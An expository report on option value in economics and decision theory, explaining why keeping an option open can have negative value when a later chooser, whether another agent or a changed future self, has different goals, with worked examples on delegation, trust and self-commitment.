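# Why an option held by a different future chooser can have negative value

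## What an option is worth when the same person will use it

An option is a course of action that someone can take later. Economists define its value as the expected gain from leaving it open compared with making the best decision available now. The idea developed in the 1960s and 1970s from work on irreversible decisions, such as damming a canyon or building over a wilderness. Investment theorists use it to work out when a firm should build a factory, and people concerned with the very long-run future use it to argue for keeping humanity's choices open.

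The usual argument for keeping options open is that whoever decides later will know more than anyone does now, better-informed decisions are better on average, and nobody has to use an option that turns out to be bad. This is nearly a theorem when the person who leaves the option open is also the person who will use it. The two-step proof rests on assumptions about the later decision that are easy to overlook because they usually hold for a single person.

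### A menu now, a choice later

The standard model has two stages. In the first, the present chooser decides which options will still be available later. These options form the menu, M. At this point the chooser knows only the probability of each possible state s of the world. In the second stage, the later chooser learns the actual state and then picks one option x from M. The utility u(x, s) measures how good it is to have picked x in state s. For now, the two choosers are the same person with the same goals, so the same u applies to both.

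If the later chooser picks the best item in every state, the menu is worth

V(M) = E[ max over x in M of u(x, s) ],

where E stands for the expectation, the average over states weighted by their probabilities. The maximum sits inside the expectation because the pick comes after the state is known.

Adding an item to the menu can never lower V. The longer menu contains everything on the shorter one, so its best item is at least as good in every state. V is the average of these best values across states, so it cannot fall either.

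A new item adds the amount by which it beats the next-best item in each state where it is best, weighted by the probability of that state. So an item that is terrible in almost every state still has some value if it is best in one unlikely state. An item that is never best adds zero, however bad it is, because the later chooser won't choose it. Closing an option, which means acting now so that nobody can take that course later, can therefore only lower V or leave it unchanged.

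Suppose someone can either go ahead with a project or do nothing. The project is worth +10 in a good state and −30 in a bad one, and the two states are equally likely. Doing nothing is worth 0 in both.

| Decision now | Good state | Bad state | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit to the project | +10 | −30 | −10 |
| Close the option | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait, learn the state, then choose | +10 | 0 | +5 |

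The project loses 10 on average, so a chooser who had to decide today should drop it, which is worth 0. A chooser who can wait will gain 10 half the time and drop the project the other half, which is worth 5 on average. The option value is the difference, 5.

The option's value depends on how uncertain the chooser is. If the good state has probability p, waiting is worth 10p and committing is worth 40p − 30. Closing the option is the better immediate decision up to p = 3/4, and waiting gains 10p over it. Above 3/4, committing is better, and waiting gains 30(1 − p) over that. The option value is therefore never negative. It peaks at 7.5 when p = 3/4, where closing and committing are equally good, and falls to zero as either state becomes certain.

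### Where the idea came from

The term "option value" has two histories, only one of which concerns learning. The other began with Weisbrod (1964), *Collective-Consumption Services of Individual-Consumption Goods*, whose argument Reiling and Anderson (1980) retell in *The Relevance of Option Value in Benefit-Cost Analysis*. In the example, a private owner runs a park of giant sequoias and can charge each visitor the most that visitor would pay. If the revenue still falls short of the costs, ordinary efficiency reasoning favours closing the park. Weisbrod objected that the revenue leaves out people who may never visit but would pay to keep the option of visiting, and whom the owner cannot charge. This "option demand" would matter most for things that people buy rarely and unpredictably, and whose supply is very expensive to restart.

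Economists then argued over whether option value was a new kind of value at all. Long replied in 1967 that it was only "the unrecognized son of that old goat, consumer's surplus", the gap between what a purchase is worth to the buyer and what the buyer pays. Lindsay compared it to an insurance premium. Cicchetti and Freeman made the insurance reading precise in 1971 by defining option value as the most a person would pay for guaranteed access, minus their expected surplus. They held that it was positive for anyone averse to risk, but Schmalensee showed a year later that it could be positive or negative. Someone who would visit the park only in years when they are rich has to pay a fixed access fee in poor years too, when they feel the loss most, so they will pay less than their expected surplus. This kind of negative option value depends on the person's attitude to risk, not on who makes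 the later choice, and it disappears if the person is neutral about risk.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, found that keeping an option open can have value even without risk aversion. Henry (1974) developed the same idea that year in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*. Developing a tract of wilderness, for example, is permanent, while preserving it for now leaves both uses available next period, when the owner will know more about what each is worth. Arrow and Fisher called this advantage quasi-option value to distinguish it from the risk premium. In the two-period version in Fisher's (1997) *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, it equals the expected value of choosing the better use after learning more, minus the expected value of the use that looks better now (E[max] −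 max[E]). By Jensen's inequality, this difference is never negative. For the project above, it is 5 − 0.

Fisher also proved that the value investment theorists place on postponing a factory is the same expression. They had described it as the value of flexibility, while environmental economists had described it as the value of information. Fisher reconciled the two by showing that neither is worth anything without the other. In the project example, keeping the project available without ever learning the state is worth 0, because the best choice is still to do nothing. Learning the state after the project is no longer available is also worth 0. Flexibility and information together are worth 5. Graham-Tomasi (1993) therefore concludes in *Quasi-Option Value* that the prospect of better research on tropical forests is itself a reason to conserve more of them today, even though the research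 may find them less valuable than people now believe.

Waiting can still be the wrong decision. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, traced a dispute on this point to a confusion between quasi-option value, which is never negative, and the net benefit of waiting, which can be. Suppose the good state has probability 9/10 and starting immediately earns an extra 4 in the first period. Waiting is worth 9. It would be worth only 6 if the chooser learned nothing in the meantime, so quasi-option value is 3. But starting immediately is worth 6 + 4 = 10, so the chooser should start. The argument for waiting also weakens when only action produces the information. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of oil off the California coast, where somebody has to drill to find out whether it exists in commercial quantities.

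Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, extended the idea from uncertainty about the world to uncertainty about oneself, by asking what can be learned from a person's choices among menus. For someone sure of their future tastes, a menu is worth as much as its best item, and adding a worse menu to a better one does not change its value, a condition that Lipman and Pesendorfer (2011), in *Temptation*, use to define the standard agent. Kreps considered people for whom a menu is at least as good as any of its subsets, but two menus combined may be strictly better than either. For example, a diner might be indifferent between a fish restaurant and a steakhouse but prefer a place that serves both. Kreps showed that such a person can be treated as if they were uncertain what they will want. The s in V(M) then stands for tonight's appetite, and the rest of the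 formula is unchanged.

That reading assumes, however, that the diner who books the table endorses in advance whatever appetite they will have at dinner. People who expect a craving they would rather not satisfy may prefer the shorter menu, a case Lipman and Pesendorfer go on to survey.

### Free information

In the companion result, the menu stays fixed and the chooser's knowledge varies. I. J. Good published it in 1967, in a three-page note answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) recounts the puzzle. A horse has one probability of winning given that the champion jockey will ride it, and another given that fact plus everything else the bettor knows. If each probability is correct relative to its own evidence, why should the bettor prefer the one based on more evidence?

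Good proved that making a free observation before choosing never lowers expected utility for an agent who maximizes expected utility and revises probabilities by conditionalization. Conditionalization, the standard rule, replaces the old probability of each hypothesis with its probability given what the agent has just learned. The observation raises expected utility unless one act would remain best whatever the agent observed.

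The proof resembles the argument about menus. For each act a and result e, let g(a, e) be the probability of e times the expected utility of a given e. Someone who chooses without looking must pick one act for all results, so the most they can expect is the maximum over a of the sum of g(a, e) over e. Someone who looks first can pick a different act for each result, so they can expect the sum over e of the maximum of g(a, e) over a. This is at least as large, because they can still pick the same act whatever they see. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to a government that wants to maximize total income. It does at least as well if it can choose the best tax regime for each US state separately as it does if it must impose a single regime on all of them.

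The information need not be perfect. Suppose the project's chooser again faces even odds and cannot learn the state, but can consult a test that is right 80% of the time in either state. A favourable report raises the probability of the good state to 0.8 and makes the project worth 2. After an unfavourable report, the chooser does nothing. Favourable reports come half the time, so the test is worth 1. If the test is right only 70% of the time, the project is worth −2 even after a favourable report, so the chooser ignores the test and its value is 0. As Ahmed and Salow stress, the guarantee covers only expectations. With the 80% test, the chooser still has a one in ten chance of going ahead in the bad state and losing 30.

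Others saw this before Good. Skyrms reports in *The Value of Knowledge* that Frank Ramsey sketched a version in an unpublished note in the 1920s, and that L. J. Savage proved a form of it in 1954. Torsell adds that the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a related argument in 1931.

The theorem has disputed premises. Ahmed and Salow describe an unmarked clock with one hand and 60 possible positions, where a glance narrows the hand's place to the true position and its two neighbours. If the hand is at 53, the possibilities are 52, 53 and 54, and two of the three are even. Someone offered a bet on "even" and a bet on "odd", each costing 60 cents and returning a dollar if it wins, will always buy the losing one after looking. The example works only if people can receive evidence without knowing which evidence they have received, since otherwise the bettor could deduce the position. Philosophers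 disagree about whether this is possible. The example is a serious objection to calling the theorem a platitude, but it does much less to weaken the everyday case for finding out before deciding.

### What the result depends on

In the two-stage model, an open option is worth at least zero if the later chooser shares the present chooser's goals, chooses competently, can act, and loses nothing by holding the option.

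Good's proof requires a high degree of competence. Skyrms points out that the agent must be certain of updating correctly and then choosing the best act, and offers as a counterexample a "compulsive loser" who weighs the evidence perfectly and then picks the worst act available. Ordinary overconfidence also breaks the result. If someone treats the 70% test as infallible, there is a 35% chance that the state is good and they go ahead, which adds an average gain of 3.5, and a 15% chance that the state is bad and they go ahead, which adds an average loss of 4.5. The option is then worth −1, even though this person wants the same things as the present chooser.

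Being unable to act later does less harm. If the later chooser has only a probability r of still being able to start the project, and otherwise nothing happens, the option is worth 5r, which can be small but never negative. Holding costs are subtracted from this value, so the project is not worth keeping open once they exceed 5, even when r is 1. These costs need not be financial. According to the forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, delay often reduces the total benefit of an action, and sometimes means missing the period in which it was possible.

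A person who misreads the evidence, or loses too much by waiting, does badly by their own standards, and better tests or smaller losses from delay would help. Neither remedy works when the later chooser has different goals. That chooser could read the state perfectly, act freely and choose exactly what the present chooser most wanted to avoid. From here on, this report assumes that the later chooser is competent, can act and loses nothing by waiting, but may want something else.

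## What an option is worth when someone else will use it

The proof that an extra option cannot hurt assumes that, in every state, the later chooser picks the item the present chooser would rank highest. When the later chooser is a different person, the maximum in V(M) must be replaced by the present chooser's value for whatever that person will actually pick. The rest of the model can stay the same, but an extra option can now hurt.

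### Acting at the right times

Take the same project as before, worth +10 in a good state and −30 in a bad one, with the two states equally likely. Let X be its worth to the present chooser compared with doing nothing. Let e be 1 if the later chooser carries the project out and 0 if not. Closing the option guarantees 0. Leaving it open brings X when e is 1 and 0 otherwise, so on average it is worth E[Xe]. The definition of covariance splits this in two:

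E[Xe] = P(e)E[X] + Cov(X, e).

P(e) is the probability that the later chooser acts. P(e)E[X] is the present chooser's expected payoff if the later chooser acted just as often but ignored the state. Since the project loses 10 on average, this term is negative unless the later chooser never acts. Cov(X, e), the covariance of X and e, is positive if the later chooser acts more often when the project is good, negative if they act more often when it is bad, and zero if the state makes no difference.

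The option has negative value when the covariance is too small to offset the average loss. Suppose the later chooser acts with probability g in the good state and b in the bad one. Then P(e)E[X] is −5(g + b) and the covariance is 10(g − b), so the option is worth 5g − 15b. If g is 90% and b is 40%, the chooser is clearly responding to the state and the covariance is +5, but the option is still worth −1.5 on average. Because the bad outcome is three times as large as the good one, the option has positive value only if the later chooser is more than three times as likely to act in the good state as in the bad one.

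E[Xe] also equals P(e) times the expected value of X given that e is 1. So the option is worth leaving open if the present chooser, on learning only that the later chooser had gone ahead, would expect the project to be worth more than doing nothing.

Four later choosers give four different answers for the same project:

| Later chooser | Acts in | P(e)E[X] | Cov(X, e) | Value of leaving the option open |
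|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed, like-minded | Good state only | −5 | +10 | +5 |
| Uninformed, like-minded | Neither state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always acts | Both states | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| Informed, opposed | Bad state only | −5 | −10 | −15 |

The informed ally and the informed opponent act equally often, so the difference of 20 between them comes entirely from the covariance. The chooser who always acts need not be hostile to the present chooser. They might want the prestige of having built something and not care how it turns out. If an indifferent chooser decided by coin toss, the option would have a value of −5.

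The table compares leaving the option open with closing it, which is the right comparison here because closing is the best decision available now. When a project is worth doing on present evidence, the later chooser has to do better than immediate action. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, describe a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. Alice would open it, since it is worth 2 on average. Bob can first rule out one of the two amounts that are not in the box, but his own payoff is Alice's plus 4 or minus 3, with equal probability. If Bob decides, he opens the box in 8 of 12 equally likely cases, and Alice gets 23/12 (about 1.92) on average. For her, that is much better than throwing the box away and slightly worse than opening it herself. Bob's knowledge adds 0.58, the covariance between his opening the box and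 its value to Alice, but his refusing to open it a third of the time loses her 0.67.

### Not knowing who will choose

The present chooser often cannot tell which kind of person will decide. Suppose the later chooser is an informed ally with probability p and otherwise someone who always acts. Leaving the project open is then worth

5p − 10(1 − p) = 15p − 10,

which is positive only if p is above 2/3. At even odds, the present chooser should close the option and accept losing the 5 that an ally would have earned.

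The break-even point depends on what non-allies would do. If the alternative to an ally is an informed opponent, the probability p of an ally has to exceed 3/4. If the alternative is someone who never touches the project, any chance of an ally is enough. So even if later choosers will "probably" share our values, we can't tell whether the option has positive value without knowing how the others would behave and how much damage they could do.

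The option's value also depends on when an ally is likely to be the one choosing. The figure of 2/3 assumes that an ally is equally likely in both states. But only the chance of an ally in the bad state matters, because in the good state an ally and a chooser who always acts would both go ahead. If that chance is 60% and an ally is certain in the good state, the overall chance is 80%, which is above 2/3, but the option is worth 5 − 15 × 0.4 = −1. The forum post *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* raises a similar worry about the option of ending civilization, which people would be least able or motivated to consider carefully in the worlds that had gone worst.

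Better information can make things worse too. Suppose the later chooser sees the result of a test before deciding, and updates correctly on it:

| What the later chooser learns | Value with a like-minded chooser | Value with an opposed chooser |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | −10 |
| A test that is right 70% of the time | 0 | −10 |
| A test that is right 80% of the time | +1 | −11 |
| The actual state | +5 | −15 |

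The two values in every row add up to −10, which is E[X]. They must, because an opponent accepts exactly what an ally with the same evidence would refuse, so exactly one of them would carry out the project in each case. Evidence that raises the option's value when an ally holds it therefore lowers the value by the same amount when an opponent does. The prospect that people will know more later is usually a reason to wait, but it becomes a reason to act now if those people want the opposite of what the present chooser wants.

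### Adding an item to a longer menu

Most later choosers will have more than one thing they could do, and an item they don't pick may still affect what a new item is worth. Let c be whatever the later chooser would pick from the menu M in a given state, and let V(M) now be the expected utility, to the present chooser, of that pick. Adding an item y changes it by

V(M with y) − V(M) = P(y chosen) × E[u(y, s) − u(c, s) | y chosen].

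So the present chooser should compare y with c, the option it would displace, only in the cases where the later chooser would take y. An informed ally takes y only when it is at least as good as c for the present chooser, so the difference is never negative, as in the single-chooser case. An informed opponent takes y only when it is at least as bad as c for the present chooser, so the difference is never positive. With any other later chooser, the difference can be positive or negative.

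An item that is good in itself can therefore do harm. *A Model of Delegated Project Choice* (Armstrong and Vickers, 2008) starts from a question of this kind in competition policy. A regulator wants to maximize total welfare, which is profits plus consumers' gains, but firms decide which mergers to propose. Suppose one merger would raise profits by 8 and cost consumers 3, while another would raise profits by 4 and benefit consumers by 4. The totals are 5 and 8, so both are better than no merger. A firm allowed to choose will take the first, so permitting it lowers total welfare by 3 if the second is also available and raises it by 5 if not. If r is the probability that the firm has both mergers to choose from, permitting the first is worth 5 − 8r on average, and the regulator should forbid it when r is above 5/8. The regulator could do this by blocking every merger that harms consumers, even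 though it also cares about profits.

In their general model, a project on the edge of the best permitted set is worth exactly as much to the principal, who sets the rules, as what the agent would pick if that project were forbidden, given that it is the agent's favourite. If the agent sometimes has more than one project to choose from, the principal does best to forbid some projects that would be better for the principal than no project.

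A bad option can also be worth adding if it replaces a worse one. The future chooser in the earlier example always carries out the project, which has an average value of −10. The present chooser could add a small pilot version, worth −2 in both states, that the future chooser would prefer to the full project. An informed ally would never use the pilot, but adding it here is worth +8 because it raises the average outcome from −10 to −2.

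All this assumes that adding y doesn't change how the later chooser picks among the other items. *Decomposing Common Agency* (2026), which studies several principals who each offer a menu to one agent, states this as a regularity condition, under which an agent who picks an item from a menu also picks it from any smaller version of that menu that still includes it. For an agent who chooses partly at random, the paper adds the condition that removing some items leaves the relative chances of the rest unchanged, which is Luce's 1959 choice axiom. So when an agent picks blindly from the whole list, adding y helps only if y is better than the average of the existing items.

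People do not always choose in this way. A committee deciding between a cheap plan and a moderate one may switch to the moderate one after somebody adds an extravagant plan that nobody votes for. In such cases the formula needs another term for the change in choices among the other options, and an option that nobody uses can have positive or negative value.

### Losses with other causes

Several other things can make an open option harmful, and they call for different remedies.

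Holding costs are the easiest to separate, because they fall on the present chooser even if P(y chosen) is zero. Someone who pays every year to keep a mothballed plant in working order loses that money regardless of who later decides whether to reopen it.

Incompetence is hard to tell apart from disagreement because the formula depends only on what the later chooser does. An option held by the overconfident ally from the single-chooser case, who treats a 70% test as infallible, is worth −1, the same as if an accurate but selfish chooser held it and behaved the same way. The difference appears with better evidence, since a 90% test would make the option worth +3 if the overconfident ally held it and −13 if an opponent did.

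Misplaced confidence and biased aims also interact. *Confidence and Organizations* (2026) analyses a principal who must either decide alone or delegate to an agent who misjudges how reliable the evidence is. If the agent is biased on average, the principal never gains by delegating to someone extremely underconfident, but can gain by delegating to someone extremely overconfident, who takes every signal at face value. The difference comes from the covariance between the agent's actions and the state. An agent who gives the evidence almost no weight hardly responds to the state, which leaves the principal with little but the bias, whereas one who gives it too much weight still tends to act at the right times.

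Bargaining differs because other people react to the menu itself. Even if an army has no intention of retreating across the bridge behind it, the enemy may attack in the hope that it will. Burning the bridge could prevent the attack. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Thomas Schelling quotes his own earlier statement that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". An unused option can also strengthen its holder. In the delegation model of *The Economics of Convex Function Intervals* (2025), an agent with a richer menu of outside options has more bargaining power, and the principal has to allow that agent more discretion to keep them from leaving.

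A single person choosing for themselves can run into any of these problems. That includes the bargaining problem, since a negotiator may be better off without an option even if they would have used it well. None of these problems occurs in the table of four choosers.

### Trusting another agent with every decision

The calculation so far concerns one option or one menu. A much stronger attitude is to prefer another agent's choice on every possible menu, without knowing what will be on it. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) compares this to giving someone power of attorney, and works out exactly when it is reasonable if the two parties want the same things and differ only in their beliefs.

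In their set-up, the present chooser is uncertain about the state and also about what the other agent believes, since the agent may believe different things in different states. Faced with a menu, the agent picks whatever has the highest expected utility according to its own beliefs. The present chooser "values" the agent if, on every menu, the agent's picks have at least as high an expected utility, by the present chooser's own probabilities, as any single item the present chooser could select now. Good's theorem guarantees this for one's own future self after free evidence and correct updating. With another agent, the guarantee requires a condition that Dorst and colleagues call total trust: whenever you learn that the agent expects a quantity to be at least some level, you expect that too. If Q is any quantity that depends on the state, A(Q) is the agent's expectation of it and t is any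 number, the condition is

E[Q | A(Q) ≥ t] ≥ t.

They proved that the present chooser values a like-minded agent if and only if they totally trust that agent.

An example from Herrmann and colleagues has two equally likely states. The agent is 80% confident of the truth in the first state and 90% confident in the second. The present chooser, at 50–50, has an expected gain of zero from a bet of 1 on either state. The agent will bet correctly in both, so delegating the decision is worth 1. Now suppose the first state is the project's good state and the second is its bad state. In the good state the agent expects 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 from going ahead, so it does. In the bad state it expects −26, so it declines. Delegating is worth +5, the same as delegating to someone who knew the state for certain.

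Dorst and colleagues also describe the reverse case, an "anti-expert" who is always 80% confident of the wrong state. This agent takes the losing bet every time, so delegating to it is worth −1. On the project, it would refrain in the good state and go ahead in the bad one, for an average of −15, so a sincere ally with these beliefs does as much damage as an informed opponent.

Total trust is necessary because without it, there is at least one menu the present chooser should keep for themselves. Suppose total trust fails because, on learning that the agent expects some quantity to be at least 10, the present chooser expects it to be only 6. Now suppose a menu offers either that quantity or a sure payment just below 10, close enough that the agent will take the payment whenever it expects less than 10. The agent then takes the uncertain quantity exactly when the present chooser thinks it is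 worth 6, so the present chooser would do better to take the sure payment every time.

The other direction is harder to prove. If some fixed item beats the agent's picks on a menu, Dorst and colleagues consider how much an item on that menu exceeds whatever the agent picks. For a suitable item, the agent's expectation of this amount is clearly positive only in states where the agent picks that item, and in those states the true amount is zero. A present chooser who learns that the agent's expectation is clearly positive therefore knows that the amount is zero, so total trust fails.

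The condition has to cover quantities, because trusting someone about the probability of every event isn't enough. In an example with three states, the present chooser trusts the agent on every probability, including conditional ones. The present chooser gives the states probabilities of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27, so a gamble that pays 29, −3 and −13 in those states has an expected loss of 0.26. But the agent expects to gain from the gamble in every state, so will always take it.

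Total trust doesn't require the present chooser to agree with the agent's exact probabilities. In the two-state example, the agent is 80% confident of the good state only when that state is actual, so anyone who learned that the agent had this confidence would become certain of the good state. They would disagree with the agent's number but would still rather have the agent choose than choose without its help. Total trust is still a demanding condition. Dorst and colleagues show that it amounts to expecting the agent's estimate of every quantity to be at least as accurate as one's own, on a very wide class of accuracy measures. Few of us would expect that of anyone, since we tend to trust people only on particular subjects, as when we trust a weather forecaster about tomorrow's rain but not about whether to throw out old food.

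### When the agent also wants something different

Herrmann and colleagues extend the analysis to an agent whose goals may also differ from the present chooser's. They distinguish an act, which leads to some consequence in each state, from the utility each party assigns to the consequences. The present chooser has the utility function u. In each state s, the agent has its own beliefs and utility function v, which together form its profile. The present chooser may not know this profile, but can ask what they would want if they learned it.

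Their Theorem 3.4 gives the condition for preferring the agent's choice on every menu. Take any two acts a and b and any possible profile. If the present chooser, after learning that profile, would expect more utility by u from a than from b, then the agent with that profile must expect more utility by v from a than from b. In symbols, for every state s,

if E[u(a) | profile in s] > E[u(b) | profile in s], then A(v(a)) > A(v(b)),

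where A is now the agent's expectation in state s. The agent is free to have its own preference only where the present chooser would be indifferent. A further consequence is that if the agent thinks one event more likely than another, the present chooser, on learning the profile, must think it at least as likely.

The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states and that both parties maximize expected utility. It also assumes that the agent is certain of its own beliefs and goals, a condition called clarity. When the agent is indifferent between two acts, it might pick either, so the present chooser cannot count on it to pick the one they prefer. At least two acts each have a single consequence that is the same in every state, and the present chooser strictly prefers one of these consequences to the other. Finally, for any two available acts and any event, there is a third available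 act that does the first if the event occurs and the second if it does not.

The result is this strict because of richness. Suppose there is one possible profile for which the present chooser would want a and the agent would pick b. We can then build a menu whose two items lead to the same result unless the agent has that profile, in which case one leads to a and the other to b. The agent knows its own profile, so if it has this one, it picks the item that leads to b. Delegating hurts the present chooser in that case and makes no difference otherwise, so they should choose from this menu themselves, however unlikely the profile is.

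If a later chooser is an informed ally with probability 99% and otherwise always acts, leaving the original project open is worth 4.85. But suppose the option is instead a project that goes ahead only if the later chooser is the kind who always acts. An ally has no use for this option and the other kind takes it, so leaving it open loses 0.1 on average. A later chooser who easily passes the 2/3 test for the original project therefore still fails the stricter test, which covers every possible menu. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that willingness to delegate every decision requires near-perfect agreement in values, and given their assumptions this is right. However, the menus that produce this result are unusual, because their outcomes depend on the later chooser's private character, and a real successor may never face one. So although the theorem is a good reason not to delegate every decision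 in advance, it gives little reason to close any particular option.

The new theorem also isn't a straightforward extension of total trust, because total trust covers agents who are unsure of their own judgment and the theorem doesn't. The agent in the two-state example lacks clarity in this sense: while 80% confident of one state, it gives 20% to a state in which its own beliefs would be different. Excluding such agents is a limitation because real experts are often unsure of themselves.

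### Why a limited set of decisions tolerates more disagreement

Herrmann and colleagues illustrate the difference with bets on rain. The present chooser thinks rain is 50% likely. The agent has the same goals and will be either 60% or 40% confident of rain. The present chooser considers the agent badly underconfident, believing that it will certainly rain if the agent is 60% confident and certainly stay dry if the agent is 40% confident. Somebody will then offer a bet that costs x and pays 1 if it rains.

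If x is below 0.4, the agent will accept regardless of its belief, and so would the present chooser. If x is above 0.6, both would refuse. In between, the agent accepts only when it is 60% confident, which is exactly when it will rain. At a price of 0.5, for example, the agent's choice is worth 0.25 on average, while the present chooser would gain nothing on average by accepting or refusing alone. So at every price, the present chooser does at least as well by delegating.

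The present chooser would still disagree with some of the agent's decisions. At a price of 0.9, an agent who is 60% confident of rain will refuse the bet, but the present chooser, on learning of that 60%, would be certain of rain and want to accept. Theorem 3.4 forbids this kind of conflict, but the conflict does no harm here because the present chooser acting alone would also have refused. To turn it into a loss, someone would have to offer a bet outside the set of plain bets on rain, one at 0.9 that takes effect only if the agent is 60% confident. Accepting that bet is worth 0.05 to the present chooser, and the agent would turn it down.

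Each extra menu is another chance for a disagreement to do harm. When there are only a few menus, many disagreements never affect what the agent picks, and others matter less than the agent's better knowledge. If the present chooser doesn't know which menus will come up but knows how likely each one is, delegation only needs to do better on average across them.

The same holds for disagreements about values. In another example from Herrmann and colleagues, a box contains −400, 25, 100 or 225 dollars with equal probability. Alice cares only about the average, which is −12.50, so she would never open it. Bob learns one amount that is not in the box before he decides, but he weighs each sum by its square root, so a loss of 400 matters to him only four times as much as a gain of 25. If he rules out the 25, he opens the box, although the remaining amounts average −25 and Alice would refuse if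 she knew what he knew. She therefore shouldn't let him make all her decisions, but letting him make this one is worth about 22.92 dollars to her, because he opens the box in half of the 12 equally likely cases and avoids the large loss in all but one. Herrmann and colleagues have Alice pay him a fee of 50 dollars and still recommend delegation. In expected dollars that fee is too high, even if she pays it only when he opens the box, but she should hire him for 20 dollars.

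## When the later chooser is a changed version of oneself

People can face the same problem with their own future choices. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. When he gives the order, the option of steering later has negative value for him because he expects the song to make him want to steer towards it. Having himself tied up is a form of commitment, which means deliberately removing later options to prevent a choice one expects to regret.

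### Plans that people will not follow

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, used Ulysses's order that his crew bind him as an epigraph, and showed that people can need to bind themselves even without an outside temptation like the Sirens. Suppose someone plans their spending over several years and everything then turns out as they expected. Strotz found that they will generally still abandon the plan if the weight they give a future pleasure depends on how far away it is.

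Suppose a person always gives a weight of 1 to immediate rewards, 0.5 to rewards a day away and 0.4 to rewards two days away. They can have a reward of 10 tomorrow or 15 the day after. Today, these are worth 5 and 6 to them, so they plan to wait. Tomorrow, the smaller reward will be immediate and the larger one a day away, so the rewards will be worth 10 and 7.5, and the person will take the 10. They will have learned nothing new and made no error. By today's weights, being free to take the 10 makes them worse off by 1.

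Strotz proved that plans avoid such reversals only if each further day of delay shrinks the weight by the same proportion, so the weight on a pleasure t days away is k^t for some constant k. If k is 0.8, the person prefers the 15 both when choosing today (9.6 against 8) and when choosing tomorrow (12 against 10).

Strotz uses "spendthrift" for a person who fails to foresee the reversal and keeps rewriting the plan. Someone who foresees it can precommit, as people do when they join savings clubs that pay poor interest. Strotz himself chose to receive his academic salary in twelve instalments a year instead of nine, although he could have used the interest. The alternative to precommitment is "consistent planning", which means choosing the best plan among those one will carry out.

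In an experiment by Casari that Lipman and Pesendorfer describe, people chose between $100 and a later $110, both when the payments were near and when they were further off. About 65% switched to the larger sum when the payments were further off. Of these, 61.5% chose to bind themselves to the larger sum when doing so was free, but only 17.9% did when it cost $2. So most of those who switched valued commitment somewhat, but few valued it highly.

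### Giving in and holding out

Strotz's later self is a separate chooser in all but name, so a menu is worth whatever the earlier self thinks of the item that the later self will pick. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer's 2001 paper *Temptation and Self-Control* added the possibility that a person resists temptation but finds it unpleasant to do so. In their model, the value of a menu A is

U(A) = max over p in A of [u(p) + v(p)] − max over q in A of v(q).

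Here u measures how good an item is by the person's long-run standard, and v measures how tempting it is. At the table, the person picks the item with the highest u + v. If they pass up the most tempting item on the menu, they incur a self-control cost equal to its v minus the v of the item they chose.

Dean's *Preference for Commitment* (2017) describes a dieter for whom salad has u = 4 and v = 0, fish has u = 2 and v = 1, and a burger has u = 1 and v = 4.

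| Menu | What the dieter eats | Long-run value of the meal | Cost of resisting | Value of the menu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | Salad | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Salad and fish | Salad | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Salad and burger | Burger | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Adding the burger makes the dieter worse off by 3 because they will eat it, which is the kind of loss a chooser with different goals causes. Adding the fish makes the dieter worse off by 1, even though they will still eat the salad. This second loss resembles a holding cost because it comes merely from having the fish available, and the formula for a different later chooser would give zero for it.

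The relative size of the two losses depends on how strong temptation is. If every v is multiplied by 1.5, the dieter still eats the salad when fish is available, but resisting the fish lowers the menu's value by 1.5, to 2.5. If every v is tripled, the dieter eats the fish and the menu's value is 2. Lipman and Pesendorfer explain that Strotz's model is the limiting case in which the chooser always gives in to temptation.

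The two losses also produce different menu rankings. Someone who expects to hold out ranks the salad-and-fish menu (3) below salad alone (4) but above fish alone (2). Someone who expects to give in is indifferent between the salad-and-burger menu and the burger alone, since both are worth 1.

Commitment can leave people worse off if they underestimate temptation. In another of Dean's examples, salad has u = 5 and v = 0, and a burger has u = 1 and v = 9, but the dieter believes that the burger's v is only 5. A contract that charges 2 for eating the burger lowers both its u and its v by 2. The dieter signs, expecting the contract to make the burger easy to refuse. But the burger's actual total under the contract is −1 + 7 = 6, compared with 5 for the salad, so the dieter eats the burger and pays the charge.

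### Two tests of the demand for commitment

In *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, Toussaert (2018) used this difference in rankings to find out which loss people were trying to avoid. 120 people in New York watched a four-digit number that changed every second, and earned $2 each time they correctly answered one of five prompts. The temptation was a sensational story that another participant had written about their own life. Reading it meant giving up the payment for one prompt.

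Before the task, each person ranked three menus: no access to the story, certain access, and a free choice during the task. A lottery then assigned each person a menu. It favoured the menus they had ranked higher, but gave everyone at least an even chance of the free choice, so Toussaert could observe what people did with an option they had preferred not to have.

Of the 120 participants, 43 (36%) ranked no access first, free choice second and certain access last, as someone would who expects to resist temptation but find it hard. Random ranking would have produced about 8%. When Toussaert reclassified people by how many cents they would give up, or how many extra minutes they would work, for a better menu, the share fell to 23%. Only 2.5% gave the ranking of someone who expects to give in. Of the 43, 27 ended up with the free choice, and only one of them read the story.

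These people would pay more to remove the story if they were curious about it (20 cents on average, against 7 for the others), but not if they thought they might read it. This suggests that they were not just insuring themselves against a small chance of giving in. People who were free to read the story also got perfect scores less often than people with no access to it (32% against 52%), though the gap was only marginally significant after Toussaert controlled for their preferences. The sample was small and each session lasted under two hours. For a mild temptation in the near future, the experiment is decent evidence that resisting is a burden, but it gives little sign that people feared what their later selves would choose.

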